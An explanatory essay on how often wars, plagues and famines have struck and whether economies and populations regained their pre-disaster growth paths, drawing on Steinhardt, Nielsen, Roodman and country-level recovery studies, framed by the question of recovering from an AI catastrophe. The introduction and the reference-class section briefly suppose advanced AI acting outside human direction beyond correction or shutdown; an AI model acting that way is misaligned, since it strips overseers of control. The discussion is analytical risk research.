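# How often catastrophes permanently change long-run growth, and whether societies could recover from an AI catastrophe

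## What does it mean for a catastrophe to bend a growth path permanently?

Wars, pandemics and famines have sometimes killed a large share of a population or destroyed a large share of what an economy produced. Economists and historians study whether the damage lasted. Some societies rebuild within a generation and return to their earlier growth path, while others grow from a lower base and never make up the difference. The question now also comes up in debates about artificial intelligence. Some researchers expect advanced AI to be capable of causing catastrophes, either by making wars and pandemics worse or by acting outside human direction in ways that people cannot readily correct or stop. No AI catastrophe on that scale has happened, so anyone asking whether people could recover from one has to start from other kinds of disaster and define recovery clearly.

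*Recovery from economic disasters* (Ćorić and Škrabić Perić, 2023) follows Robert Barro and José Ursúa in defining an economic disaster as a cumulative fall of at least 10 percent in output or consumption per person over one or more years. Output here means gross domestic product (GDP), the value of the goods and services a country produces in a year.

### Four outcomes

Because modern economies usually grow, "recovery" from a catastrophe can mean two things. Output can return to its pre-disaster level, or it can return to the path it would have followed without the disaster. The second is a harder test, because an economy that has only regained its old level is still poorer than it would have been had it kept growing. Ćorić and Škrabić Perić criticize an earlier calculation for counting the years until output regains its pre-disaster level, which does not show that the economy has regained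 what it lost.

Measured against the old path, a catastrophe can end in four ways:

- Return to the old path. The economy grows faster than it used to for some years, closes the gap, and settles back to its earlier rate.
- Level loss. Growth resumes at its earlier rate but from a lower base, so the gap to the old path stays constant in percentage terms.
- Growth-rate loss. Growth itself is slower afterwards, and the gap widens every year.
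- Higher path. The economy overtakes the old path and stays above it.

Hsiang and Jina's study of tropical cyclones, *The Causal Effect of Environmental Catastrophe on Long-Run Economic Growth* (2014), collects the reasons economists have given for expecting output after a disaster to return to its earlier trend, stay below it, or rise above it. Output could return to trend because the surviving machines and buildings earn more when they are scarce, which draws in investors and workers until output recovers. It could stay below trend because families replace their homes with money that would otherwise have gone into productive investment, and nothing later makes up for this. It could rise above trend if firms replace outdated equipment with modern equipment they would not otherwise have bought, or if aid and disruption stimulate innovation. Cerra, Fatás and Saxena, in *Hysteresis and Business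 Cycles*, describe models in which ordinary recessions have a similar result, as uncompetitive firms close and idle resources go into research.

Hsiang and Jina do not list a growth-rate loss, and it is the hardest of the four to explain. In their work on recessions in *Inflation and Activity* (2015), Blanchard, Cerutti and Summers point out that output growth stays lower for good only if productivity growth does. The event would have to change behaviour or institutions in a way that permanently slows research or the movement of workers and capital to better uses. Their examples are mild, such as tighter limits on financial risk-taking or taxes that discourage entrepreneurs. A catastrophe could in principle do worse, for instance by bringing to power a regime that suppresses innovation for generations.

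A temporary slowdown causes a level loss. If growth runs slightly below normal for fifteen years and then returns to normal, the economy ends up on a lower, parallel path without a visible crash. Hsiang and Jina describe cyclone damage this way.

Climate economists use the terms "level effect" and "growth effect" differently from most other economists. *The Effects of Climate and Weather on Economic Output* (Dong and Tol, 2025) explains that, in climate economics, bad weather has a "level" effect if output returns to its old path once the weather is back to normal, and a "growth" effect if the loss persists. What most other economists would call a level loss therefore counts as a "growth" effect in climate economics.

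### A worked example

Suppose an economy with an output of 100 has been growing 2 percent a year, and a catastrophe cuts its output to 70. If growth resumes at 2 percent, output is back at 100 after about 18 years. Without the catastrophe it would have reached 143 by then, so the economy is still 30 percent below its old path, and it will stay 30 percent below for as long as it grows at 2 percent.

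To regain its old path, the economy has to grow faster than that path. At 4 percent a year, this takes about 18 years, the same time an economy growing at 2 percent takes to return to its old level, because the faster economy gains on the old path by about 2 percent a year. At 3 percent, it takes about 37 years. Regaining the path does not make up for the output lost along the way, which at 4 percent growth totals about three and a half years of pre-disaster output.

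A catastrophe could instead cause no crash but lower the growth rate from 2 to 1.5 percent. Hardly anyone would notice for a while. Output would be about 5 percent below the old path after ten years and 9 percent below after twenty. The gap would pass 30 percent, the size of the one-off loss, after about 73 years and reach about 39 percent after a century. A catastrophe that did both, a 30 percent fall and then growth of 1.5 percent, would leave output 57 percent below the old path after a century.

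| Output (year before the catastrophe = 100) | Just after | 18 years | 50 years | 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old path, 2 percent growth | 100 | 143 | 269 | 724 |
| Return to the old path: 4 percent until it catches up, then 2 | 70 | 142 | 269 | 724 |
| Level loss: 2 percent throughout | 70 | 100 | 188 | 507 |
| Growth-rate loss: no crash, 1.5 percent throughout | 100 | 131 | 211 | 443 |
| Higher path: 4 percent for 25 years, then 2 | 70 | 142 | 306 | 824 |

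If a catastrophe destroys a share *d* of output, and annual growth is *g* before and *h* after, then *t* years later output is (1 − *d*) × ((1 + *h*) / (1 + *g*))^*t* times its level on the old path. When *h* equals *g*, output stays at 1 − *d* of the old path. When *h* is even slightly below *g*, output shrinks toward zero relative to the old path, however small *d* was.

Growth on the higher path in the table settles back to 2 percent, but it could stay higher. Bendavid and Papell's *The Great Wars, The Great Crash, and the Unit Root Hypothesis* describes a sudden drop in GDP followed by growth at roughly double the earlier rate, which continues for decades after output passes its original path.

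### Total output, output per person and population

Because catastrophes also kill people, their economic effect depends on whether one measures total output or output per person. If total output falls by 30 percent and nobody dies, output per person also falls by 30 percent. If a tenth of the population dies, output per person falls by about 22 percent. If 40 percent die, it rises by about 17 percent, so the survivors are richer by the measure economists use most often.

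That last case is more plausible than it looks. In their work on the Black Death, the plague that reached Europe in the 1340s, Jedwab, Johnson and Koyama describe two opposing forces. One is Malthusian, after the economist Thomas Malthus. In a Malthusian economy land is scarce, so when population falls, each survivor has more land and produces more. As population grows back, income per person drifts down again. The other force is Smithian, after Adam Smith. Dense markets let people specialise, which makes them more productive. When a plague breaks up trade networks, trading costs more, people specialise less, and incomes fall.

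In the pure Malthusian case, the apparent effect of a catastrophe depends on what a researcher measures and when. Over the first few decades, incomes are above their old path but population is far below its own. Much later, both are back on their old paths.

*The Economic Consequences of War* (2022), a column by economists reposted on Naked Capitalism, notes that after a modern war, income per person can recover while the population and the capital stock (machines, buildings, roads) remain smaller. Such a country is back on its old path for income per person but has a level loss in total output.

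The best measure depends on the question. Output per person comes closest to measuring how well off the survivors are. Total output and population are relevant to how large a civilisation is and what it can undertake. None of the three counts the deaths as a loss in their own right, and a society can return to its old path on all three without undoing any of those deaths.

### The old path is an estimate

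Nobody observes the old path. Researchers have to construct it, and every gap they report depends on how they did so.

The simplest method extends the earlier trend, but even that requires several decisions. Blanchard and colleagues left out the two years before each recession, because a boom in those years would have set the trend too high, and left out more where credit had grown unusually fast. They fitted the trend over both four and ten years, since a short window picks up temporary swings and a long one can miss a recent change in the underlying rate. Then they lowered the trends, mainly because growth in most of their countries had been slowing since the 1960s, largely for reasons unconnected to recessions. This substantially reduced the number of recessions after which output seemed to fall short. If growth was going to slow from 2 to 1.5 percent anyway, extending the 2 percent line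 would show a gap of 9 percent twenty years after a catastrophe that did no lasting harm.

The opposite error is to fit the trend to the years after the disaster as well as the years before. The trend line then bends down with the damaged economy, so output returns to "trend" even if the loss is permanent. Economists often estimate potential output, the long-term trend, by smoothing actual output. Valerie Cerra and Sweta Saxena point out in the IMF's *The Economic Scars of Crises and Recessions* (2018) that these estimates need constant revision if shocks shift the trend permanently.

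Researchers can instead use other countries to estimate how a country would have grown without the catastrophe. A column in Naked Capitalism compares each country at war with several estimates of the path it would have followed in peace, including a simple average of economies not at war and a synthetic control, a weighted blend of other countries chosen to resemble that country before the war. This works only if some countries escaped the event. If a catastrophe struck the whole world, researchers would have to go back to extending the earlier trend.

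Even if the gap is real, the catastrophe may not have caused it. Blanchard and colleagues raise two other explanations. A common cause may lie behind both the crash and the weakness that follows, or prospects may have already worsened and brought on the crash. For example, a state in long decline may be more likely to be invaded.

### What "permanent" can mean in data

When economists call a loss permanent based on data, they mean that the gap had not closed by the last year they could observe. The length of time they observe varies widely. Blanchard and colleagues measured the gap from three to seven years after each recession. Hsiang and Jina define the long run as the twenty years after a storm. Ćorić and Škrabić Perić can follow an economy for much longer, because their annual output figures for the United States begin in 1790.

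Slow damage and slow recovery are both hard to detect over short periods. If a catastrophe lowers the growth rate by half a percentage point, output in the seventh year is only about 3 percent below its earlier path, which could pass for noise. An economy that starts with a 30 percent gap and closes 1 percent of what remains each year will still have a gap of about 25 percent after two decades, and will need some 69 years to halve it. Statistical tests of whether output returns to trend cannot reliably tell such an economy from one that never recovers, so Ćorić and Škrabić Perić distinguish a "highly persistent" loss from a permanent one.

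### Choosing a reference class

Estimating how likely a kind of catastrophe is, or how societies tend to fare after it, requires a set of past events to count. Forecasters call this set the reference class, and the number of such events per year the base rate. But any event belongs to many sets. Hájek's *The reference class problem is your problem too* makes the general point that the probability of something can change with how one classifies it.

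The choice of reference class often makes little difference. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (AI as Normal Technology), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give the example of a car insurer, whose estimate of a driver's risk might shift by about 20 percent depending on which past drivers it uses for comparison. Estimates for AI vary far more. In *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, Freitas-Groff (2023) assembled reference classes for the chance that superhuman AI causes human extinction by 2070, including asteroid strikes and similar threats, earlier inventions that looked dangerous, and the fate of other species once humans arrived. Different ways of interpreting and combining these classes produced estimates from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6.

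The choice of reference class matters as much for recovery as for frequency. Steinhardt's *Analyzing the Historical Rate of Catastrophes* looks at two classes: events that killed a notable share of humanity, nearly all of them wars, famines and epidemics, and extinctions of other species. Comparing an AI catastrophe to wars and epidemics means studying how fast societies that mostly survived caught up, whereas a species that humans hunted to extinction offers no recovery to study.

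Narayanan and Kapoor think none of these comparisons can support a numerical estimate. They argue that a reference class is useful only to the extent that the process behind the past events resembles the process behind the new one, and they see no past event that resembles developing superintelligent AI or losing control of it. Freitas-Groff concedes that the two sides can end up trading rival reference classes, but replies that some classes are more plausible than others and that it helps to see which ones a high or low estimate depends on. Steinhardt replies that base rates help isolate what is new about the present. He sees little reason to worry about AI just because it is a new technology, since many technologies have come and gone without a catastrophe of this size, but he does see reason to worry about its ability to copy itself and coordinate in groups, because epidemics and armies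 share those properties.

The sceptics' case is strongest against putting a single probability on extinction. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves allow that past catastrophes can offer qualitative insight. Much of what we want to know about recovery is qualitative, including what the societies that caught up still had afterwards, such as usable land, skilled people or neighbours who escaped the damage, and whether a given AI catastrophe would leave those in place.

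## How often have catastrophes struck, and does world population show them?

To estimate how often catastrophes strike, Jacob Steinhardt, an AI researcher at Berkeley, compiled his data for *Analyzing the Historical Rate of Catastrophes* from Wikipedia. He used a script to collect the site's lists of wars, famines, epidemics, natural disasters and forced labour, then divided each event's death toll by world population in the year it began. He left out genocides, because many happened during wars and the war tolls already include them. He also left out industrial and other technological disasters, which killed far fewer people.

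Of the events on these lists, 85 killed at least 0.1 percent of humanity. These were 33 wars, 28 famines, 15 epidemics, 6 episodes of forced labour and 3 natural disasters. The Taiping Rebellion in nineteenth-century China appears twice, as a war and as a famine. A stricter list has 17 events that each killed at least 1 percent of humanity in less than a decade. The table in Steinhardt's draft, *Base Rates for Catastrophe*, shows eight famines, five epidemics and four wars, but his text gives four epidemics and five wars.

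### Base rates by severity

Since 1500 there have been 51 events of the milder kind, about one a decade, and 11 of the stricter kind, a base rate of about 2 percent a year.

Steinhardt estimated the rate of worse events from how frequency changes with severity. Among events that killed at least 1 percent of humanity, those ten times as deadly are roughly ten times as rare. An event that kills 10 percent of humanity should then have a rate of 0.2 percent a year, or one every five centuries, which gives a chance of about 5 percent over 25 years. Below 1 percent, the rule doesn't match his count. It predicts one event every five years that kills 0.1 percent of humanity, but he counts fewer than one a decade, perhaps because many smaller events went unrecorded.

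The 0.2 percent figure is an extrapolation, because no event since 1500 has come close to killing 10 percent of humanity. The deadliest, the Second World War, killed 3.1 percent. Nine of the other ten killed between 1.1 and 1.7 percent. If the rule held exactly, we would expect five or six of the eleven to have killed more than 2 percent, but only two did. With so few events, this could be chance. But the evidence for much larger catastrophes consists of two plagues, the Black Death (27.2 percent) and the Plague of Justinian in the sixth century (14.9 percent). Two events in about two thousand years is a rate of 0.1 percent a year. At that rate, the chance of such a catastrophe over 25 years would be about 2.5 percent, half what the 0.2 percent figure implies.

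Using an average rate also assumes that catastrophes occur independently, and they often don't. Three of the 17 struck within forty years: a famine in Europe in 1315, one in China in 1333, and the Black Death. Steinhardt notes that a cooling climate probably contributed to both famine and plague, and that hungry people were more likely to die of the disease. The risk is therefore higher than average during bad periods and lower during calm ones.

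The ten-year limit excludes slow catastrophes such as the Mongol conquests, which Steinhardt's working notes put at 9.3 percent of humanity over two centuries, and the fall of China's Ming dynasty, at 4.7 percent over 65 years. Slow catastrophes can ruin a society as thoroughly as fast ones, so the stricter list undercounts events that could cause lasting damage.

### A survey that asks whether the deaths mattered

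In *Impacts of demographic catastrophes*, Nielsen (2013) listed 31 events between AD 2 and about 1900 that each killed a million people or more, and asked whether they were large enough to disturb the growth of world population. He used the highest death tolls he could find to avoid understating the size of the catastrophes.

Even so, 84 percent of these catastrophes killed less than 5 percent of the world's people, and almost half killed less than 1 percent. Five killed more than 10 percent, all before 1400. Nielsen thinks only two of these five, the An Lushan rebellion in eighth-century China (15.4 percent) and the Black Death (19.7 percent), could have noticeably affected world population, even temporarily.

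He says that losses of up to about 10 percent can be ignored and that even a 20 percent loss is unlikely to affect the overall trend, but these cut-offs are judgements that he does not test. Whether a loss lasts depends on both its size and how fast the population grows afterwards.

More broadly, Nielsen argues that there was never an era of Malthusian stagnation, in which famine, disease and scarce land held population growth close to zero until around 1800. Most researchers believe there was, and his survey does little to support his view. Population also grows back after a catastrophe in a Malthusian economy, so both sides would expect small, quickly repaired losses.

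### How reliable are the death tolls?

The two lists overlap, and where they do the numbers often disagree.

| Event | Steinhardt: deaths (share of humanity) | Nielsen: deaths (share of humanity) |
|---|---|---|
| Plague of Justinian, from 541 | 39 million (14.9%) | 25 million (12.5%) |
| An Lushan rebellion, 750s–763 | 13 million (4.6%) | 36 million (15.4%) |
| European famine, from 1315 | 8 million (1.7%) | 7.5 million (2.0%) |
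| Black Death, 1340s–1350s | 122 million (27.2%) | 75 million (19.7%) |
| Mexican smallpox epidemic, 1520 | 6 million (1.3%) | 4 million (0.8%) |
| Deccan famine in India, from 1630 | 7 million (1.4%) | 2 million (0.3%) |
| Bengal famine, from 1769 | 10 million (1.2%) | 10 million (1.2%) |

For the European famine, sources disagree on the population as well as the death toll. Nielsen gives fewer deaths but a larger share of the population killed, because he assumes that fewer people were alive.

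The An Lushan rebellion is the best-known case of an inflated death toll. Chinese officials recorded nearly 53 million people in 755 and only 17 million in 760, and the difference of 36 million became the death toll. But the rebellion also wrecked the registration system, so many of the missing people were probably alive and unregistered. Nielsen calls the figure almost certainly too high and mentions an alternative of 13 million, which Steinhardt uses. With 13 million deaths, the rebellion killed less than 6 percent of Nielsen's estimated world population, below his 10 percent threshold. That leaves the Black Death as the only single event on his list that might have noticeably affected world population.

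Estimates for the Antonine Plague, which struck the Roman Empire in the second century, have moved even more. A historian in 1910 thought it had killed half the empire's people. Another, in 1961, put the toll at 1 to 2 percent, and a 1973 study raised that to between 7 and 10 percent. Nielsen quotes the demographers Susan Watkins and Jane Menken, who found that recorded death rates "are largest when the supporting evidence is skimpiest".

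Missing records bias the count in the opposite direction. Steinhardt's stricter list has 11 events in the five centuries since 1500 and only six in the seventeen centuries before. All six struck Europe, the Mediterranean or Asia, where chroniclers recorded them. Africa south of the Sahara and the Americas before Columbus have no entries, and it is hard to believe that they had no catastrophes. He therefore calculates his rates from 1500 onwards. The number of recorded events jumps again around 1850, and he suspects that better reporting explains much of the increase. He finds no statistically significant change in the rate between 1500 and 1900, but the test has little power because the events are rare and the period covers only four centuries.

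The recorded death tolls of early catastrophes are probably too high, and the lists of those catastrophes incomplete. Correcting the tolls would lower the estimated rate of the worst events, and adding the missing events would raise the rate of lesser ones, but nobody knows by how much.

### The quiet since about 1960

Catastrophes have been rarer since the middle of the twentieth century. Among events that killed at least 0.1 percent of humanity, Steinhardt counts nine famines in the first half of the century and one in the second, the Great Chinese Famine of 1959 to 1961. Major wars fell from five to one, the Korean War. Epidemics fell only from two to one, and COVID-19 followed in 2019.

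No event since the Second World War has made his stricter list, though the Chinese famine came close, killing 29 million people, or 0.98 percent of the world's population. This gap of eighty years is not very surprising. If such events have a steady 2 percent chance of happening each year, the chance of going that long without one is about one in five.

The causes of the calm are therefore more informative than its length. Steinhardt credits the decline in famines to better food production and storage, and hopes it will last. He attributes the decline in wars to American dominance, which he thinks may now be weakening. He also considers whether to measure the frequency of catastrophes against economic growth instead of calendar time. World output doubled about as many times between 1900 and today as between the year 0 and 1900, so if catastrophes kept pace with growth, there should be far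 more of them per decade now than in the past. He sees no sign of that.

### What world population shows

A catastrophe that changed humanity's long-run path should show up in world population. Nielsen's *No stagnation in the growth of population* (2013) plots estimates of world population from AD 1 to 1800 and finds a single small disturbance. He links it to five catastrophes that, by his figures, killed 139 million people in little more than a century: the Mongol conquests, the two famines of the early fourteenth century, the Black Death and the fall of China's Yuan dynasty. Otherwise he sees a smooth curve, and he concludes that populations recovered quickly.

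How large the dent looks depends on how one draws the earlier growth path. David Roodman, then at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, assembled a long series of world population for *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (2020).

| Year | 200 | 1000 | 1200 | 1300 | 1400 | 1500 | 1600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| World population (millions) | 190 | 265 | 360 | 360 | 350 | 438 | 556 |

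World population stopped growing in the century of the Mongol conquests and fell slightly in the century of the Black Death. Whether it had recovered by 1500 depends on the baseline. If growth had continued at the rate of the two centuries before 1200, the world would have had about 570 million people in 1500, and the actual population was 23 percent lower. If growth had continued at the slower rate of the thousand years before 1200, the population in 1500 would have been 436 million, and by that measure the world was back on its old path within 150 years of the plague. The data don't show which baseline is right.

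The data may not support either calculation. Roodman took his figures up to 1400 from a 1978 atlas by Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones, and his figures from 1500 on from the economist Angus Maddison, so part of the fifteenth-century rebound may come from the change of source. He uses margins of error of 75 percent either way for the year 1 and 25 percent for 1700. Interpolating between them gives about 34 percent for 1400, which is more than the higher estimate of the share of humanity killed by the Black Death.

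McEvedy and Jones wrote of their methods that "we haven't just pulled numbers out of the sky. Well, not often." In *We Do Not Know the Population of Every Country in the World*, the economic historian Timothy Guinnane calls their figures before 1500 little more than guesses for most countries. What We Owe the Future's *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history* (2023), which compares six long-run datasets, describes the method behind all of them as "educated guess-work".

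Nielsen is reassured that estimates of world population, described as independent, mostly agree to within 10 percent, but Roodman reports that the compilers copied and adjusted one another's figures. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence that the figures are accurate. Even for recent years, the uncertainty can exceed the death toll of a catastrophe. Estimates for 1950 in a US Census Bureau table range from 2,400 to 2,558 million, a gap of 158 million, which is more than twice the death toll of the Second World War.

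### What world output shows

Roodman was mainly interested in total world output, which he estimated back to 10,000 BCE. His plain-language account, *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020), explains that the world economy has on average grown faster as it became larger. He fitted a curve in which each doubling of output raises the growth rate by nearly half, and added random shocks to represent events such as plagues and wars. He then simulated 10,000 alternative histories. Actual world output stays mostly between the 40th and 60th percentiles of these simulations.

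That fit uses the whole series, so it partly tests the curve on the same data used to fit it. Roodman also ran a harder test by predicting each data point from earlier ones only. Actual output in 1820 was at the 95th percentile of the predictions, and output in 1870 and 1913 was above the 90th. The four points since 1990 were unusually low. The largest departures from the predictions are therefore the Industrial Revolution and the slower growth of recent decades, neither of which is a catastrophe.

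This is weak evidence that catastrophes do no lasting harm, because the harder test starts in 1600 and skips the Black Death. Starting earlier would not have helped much, because Roodman had no direct estimates of income per person for most dates before 1500 and assumed that it rose and fell with population. His series therefore shows income per person falling between 1300 and 1400, while historians think it rose in Europe after the plague. The 4 percent fall in total output over that century follows from the same assumption and the population guesses.

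The evidence for the twentieth century is firmer. World output grew by only about 0.6 percent a year between 1940 and 1950, compared with 2.2 percent from 1913 to 1940. It then grew by 4.6 percent a year in the 1950s, and by 1960 it was about 8 percent above an extension of the 1913–1940 trend. That trend is a low baseline because it includes World War I and the Great Depression. Still, World War II, the largest war in history, did not leave world output below that trend for long.

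If Roodman's curve is right, though, catastrophes in the distant past had permanent effects. On that curve, a smaller economy grows more slowly, so a loss of output also lowers the growth rate afterwards. Ignoring random shocks, and using the central estimate that the curve reaches infinity in 2047, a 27 percent loss of world output in 1350 would delay every later level of output by about 130 years. Output in 1820 would be less than half of what it would otherwise have been.

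Roodman does not treat the curve as a literal forecast. He notes that because the model has only one variable, it leaves out the Malthusian rebound in population. He thinks this omission makes the model unrealistically unstable, and it would also lead the model to exaggerate the lasting effect of a plague.

Ben Garfinkel examined the evidence on growth before the industrial era in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020) and found very little support for a long, smooth acceleration. Most of the early data are extremely unreliable. As far as he could tell, one widely used set of estimates for 10,000 to 400 BCE comes from a single speculative paragraph in an older book. He thinks a one-off jump around the Industrial Revolution fits the data at least as well. One reader agreed that the figures for the years 1 to 1500 are too noisy to use, but argued that acceleration is plain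 after 1500 and that a continuous curve needs fewer adjustable numbers than a series of separate jumps.

Others take positions in between. A post on the blog Cold Takes, *A note on historical economic growth*, calls the past data a reasonable but ambiguous fit with accelerating growth. Tom Davidson, a colleague of Roodman's, observes in *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth* that if new ideas become steadily harder to find, growth can keep accelerating only when extra output leads to more people. Models with this condition easily explain why growth has not accelerated since 1880.

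The dispute affects how to interpret every catastrophe before 1800. If growth was already accelerating, each large loss delayed all later growth. If growth was close to flat until a single transition, the world could have fully recovered from a loss in 1350, unless that loss changed when the transition happened.

### Why a smooth total can hide ruin

World totals weight every region by its size. A region with 2 percent of the world's people could lose nine-tenths of them, and the world total would fall by less than 2 percent, which is within the error of any estimate before modern censuses. Growth elsewhere can offset even that loss. Roodman notes that Eurasia dominates the world total throughout his series, which is one reason he did not try to model regions separately.

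Widely spaced data also hide catastrophes. The Great Chinese Famine, which killed just under 1 percent of humanity, is plainly visible in yearly figures. In Roodman's series, world population grew by 57 million in 1959, 46 million in 1960 and 40 million in 1961, and the yearly increase was back up to 65 million by 1963. The famine appears only as a slowdown because births in the rest of the world outnumbered the deaths, and it would not show up at all in figures taken once a century.

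The regional death tolls in Nielsen's survey are far worse than his global percentages suggest. The Bengal famine killed 1.2 percent of humanity and about 30 percent of Bengal's population. A famine in Finland in 1696 killed 25 to 30 percent of the population, but it is not among his 31 events because Finland had too few people for a million to die.

The Americas after European contact are the extreme case. Nielsen cites estimates that smallpox killed 25 to 50 percent of Mexico's people in 1520 and 1521, and that a later epidemic, probably typhus, killed 60 to 90 percent in 1531 and 1532. In the Andes, four waves of disease between 1524 and 1591 each killed 15 to 50 percent. If no births had replaced the dead between waves, only 14 to 22 percent of the original population would have been left. Over the same century, world population rose from 438 to 556 million, faster than in any earlier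 century in Roodman's series.

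## How much of the loss is regained after an economic disaster?

Catastrophes show up more clearly in data for individual countries than in world totals. For a few dozen countries, economists have yearly figures for output per person going back a century or more, which cover many economic disasters and the decades after them. By pooling disasters of every cause, they can estimate how much of the loss a typical country regains, and how fast. They mostly use two methods.

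### Testing whether output returns to its trend

The older method is the unit root test. Let θ be the share of any gap between output and its trend that remains a year later. If θ is 0.99, the economy closes 1 percent of the remaining gap each year. If θ is 1, the gap never closes, and statisticians call this case a unit root.

The test assumes that θ is 1 unless the data clearly contradict this, so it cannot reliably distinguish a very slow recovery from no recovery.

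A country might recover from small recessions but never from large ones, so Ćorić and Škrabić Perić applied a version of the test separately to the worst 5 and 10 percent of outcomes in each of 38 countries. They could reject a unit root only for Belgium, Switzerland, Indonesia and Russia. In the rich countries, unusually good years were less likely than bad ones to have permanent effects.

Such a test can establish little. For example, an earlier draft by Ćorić and Škrabić Perić estimated θ for Canada in its worst years at about 0.87. If that held every year, half of any gap would disappear in about five years, but the test still could not rule out a permanent loss.

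### Following output year by year

Ćorić and Škrabić Perić therefore turned to local projections, a method that estimates the average loss separately for each later year. To estimate the loss after 20 years, they record how much output grew over the 20 years following each year in each country. Then they compare the years in which a disaster began with the years in which none did, adjusting for each country's average growth and its growth over the previous four years. They repeat this for every interval up to 60 years to trace the average loss over time.

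Earlier researchers usually estimated a single equation for year-to-year growth and applied it repeatedly to project later years. Teulings and Zubanov, in *Is Economic Recovery a Myth?*, showed that the results are very sensitive to mistakes in that equation, because the errors build up with each step. Local projections avoid this by estimating the effect at each later year directly, but the simple version ignores further disasters that strike in between. Teulings and Zubanov proposed a correction, which Ćorić and Škrabić Perić adopted.

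They applied the method to two datasets, one covering 180 disasters in 38 countries over two centuries and the other covering 204 disasters in 182 countries since the Second World War. The OECD countries in the table are the mostly rich members of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development.

| Disasters | Largest average loss | After 20 years | Latest estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
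| All 180 in the long dataset | 26% in the first four years | 20% | 8% in year 53, about zero in year 60 |
| OECD countries in the long dataset | about 27% in the first four years | 13% | about zero after year 57 |
| Other countries in the long dataset | 30% in year 13 | 28% | 7% in year 60 |
| 204 since the Second World War | 34% in year 11 | 27% | 23% in year 40 |

On average, a country in the long dataset needed more than half a century to regain its old path. Ćorić and Škrabić Perić illustrate the size of the loss with an economy that would normally grow 48.6 percent in 20 years. They subtract the 20 percent loss and get growth of 28.6 percent, which understates the damage. Total output would be 20 percent lower than it would otherwise have been, so the economy would have grown by only about 19 percent.

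The half-century figure is less reliable than the earlier ones. The average loss was still 8.2 percent in year 53, and the next year's estimate was too imprecise to distinguish from zero. The data also end in 2009, so year 53 can be measured only for disasters that began by 1956.

The newer dataset covers more recent disasters, but it tracks losses for only 40 years after each one. Nearly all of these disasters happened outside the rich world, so the fair comparison is with the poorer countries in the long dataset. The average loss after 40 years was 23.3 percent for the recent disasters and 20.4 percent for those poorer countries. There is no sign here that modern economies recover faster, and it is too early to know whether the affected countries will ever return to their pre-disaster path.

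Ćorić and Škrabić Perić also split the long dataset by cause. They counted a disaster as a war disaster if a war began in the same year or the year before, and as a financial disaster if a financial crisis did. This gave them 50 war disasters and 99 financial ones. The war disasters were deeper on average, and the financial ones lasted longer. Some disasters fall into both groups, and the timing doesn't prove that the war or crisis caused the fall.

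Some of these disasters may only have been the end of a boom. Output per person in the United States fell by more than 10 percent between 1945 and 1947 and didn't rebound, but it had been abnormally high because of war production. To check whether such cases distort the average, Ćorić and Škrabić Perić dropped the 69 disasters that followed a decade of unusually fast growth. The size and duration of the average loss barely changed.

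### Estimates of permanent loss

Other economists have concluded that much of the loss is never regained. Cerra and Saxena (2008), in *Growth Dynamics*, found that output did not rebound significantly after financial crises and rebounded only partly after civil wars. Writing for the IMF in 2018, they estimated the persistent loss at 5 percent after a balance of payments crisis (when a country runs short of foreign currency), 10 percent after a banking crisis and 15 percent after both. They also used newer data to extend the finding to ordinary recessions, and concluded that all of these events typically leave output below its earlier trend.

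After a banking crisis, growth on average returns to about its old rate, but output remains below its earlier trend. *What's the Damage*, by Abiad, Balakrishnan and colleagues, covers 88 banking crises since the early 1970s. Seven years after a crisis, output was on average about 10 percent below the earlier trend. Growth in the last four of those years was only 0.2 percentage points a year below its old rate, a difference too small to distinguish from zero. The paper attributes the lost output in roughly equal parts to lower employment, less capital per worker and lower productivity, and only productivity partly recovered. Applying the same method to the Great Depression, it found that world output in 1936 was 27 percent below its earlier trend, although growth had returned to normal by 1934.

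A financial crisis may be partly a symptom of a decline already under way, but an earthquake doesn't depend on the state of the economy. *Unmitigated disasters?* (von Peter, von Dahlen and Saxena, 2024) finds that major natural disasters between 1960 and 2011 cost countries a lasting 2 to 4 percent of GDP, on top of the direct damage. These events were much smaller than the economic disasters above, and the median one destroyed property worth about 0.5 percent of a year's GDP. The lasting cost came from uninsured damage. Insured damage had little effect on output and sometimes raised it, probably because insurance pays for rebuilding, often with money from abroad.

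*Crises and Recoveries in an Empirical Model of Consumption Disasters* (Nakamura, Steinsson and colleagues, 2010) is the most detailed attempt to separate temporary from permanent losses. It covers consumption per person in 24 countries since 1890. In its model, each year of a disaster brings two shocks. The first lowers consumption by 11 percent on average, but half of the remaining effect fades each year. The second permanently lowers the path to which consumption returns, by 2.5 percent on average. An average disaster lasts six years and leaves consumption about 27 percent below its old path. About half of that loss is later regained, and consumption settles 14 percent below the old path.

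These shares depend heavily on the model. In an earlier draft with the same title, Ursua, Steinsson and colleagues (2008) estimated that consumption fell by 19 percent in the average disaster and that about two-thirds of the fall was permanent. That is a lasting loss of about 13 percent, almost the same as in the later version, although the two versions differ on the size of the fall and the share regained.

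### Why the estimates differ

Nakamura and colleagues found a lasting loss of 14 percent across 24 countries, 17 of them in the OECD. This is close to the 13 percent that Ćorić and Škrabić Perić found for OECD countries after 20 years. Their findings differ mainly for the years after that.

The estimated share of the loss that is regained depends largely on how one interprets the growth that followed the Second World War. Ćorić and Škrabić Perić compare each country with its own average growth over the whole period, so the fast growth of the 1950s and 1960s counts toward recovery. When they also allowed for worldwide good and bad years, the losses remained very persistent, though less precisely estimated. Nakamura and colleagues instead let each country's normal growth rate change in 1946 and again in 1973, so none of the extra growth from a higher normal rate after 1946 counts as recovery.

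The size of Japan's lasting loss from the war depends heavily on the growth trend used for comparison. Nakamura and colleagues estimate that Japan's normal consumption growth was 0.5 percent a year before 1946 and 7.5 percent from 1946 to 1972, and that the disaster of 1940 to 1952 left a lasting loss of 41 percent. That figure assumes consumption would have grown at 7.5 percent after 1946 even without the war. At the same growth rates, Japan had caught up with its pre-war trend at some point in the 1950s. The 41 percent figure greatly overstates the permanent damage if the boom was partly a rebound from the war, but a comparison with the pre-war trend hides the damage if the boom would have come anyway. We can't tell from the growth figures alone which is right.

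Nakamura and colleagues also limited how slowly the temporary part of a loss could fade, so that their model could not explain growth in one decade by a disaster several decades earlier. At the slowest rate they allowed, half of the temporary loss would be gone in under seven years. Their estimate is well within this limit, but a recovery spread over fifty years, like the one Ćorić and Škrabić Perić describe, would appear in their results as a permanent loss combined with faster normal growth.

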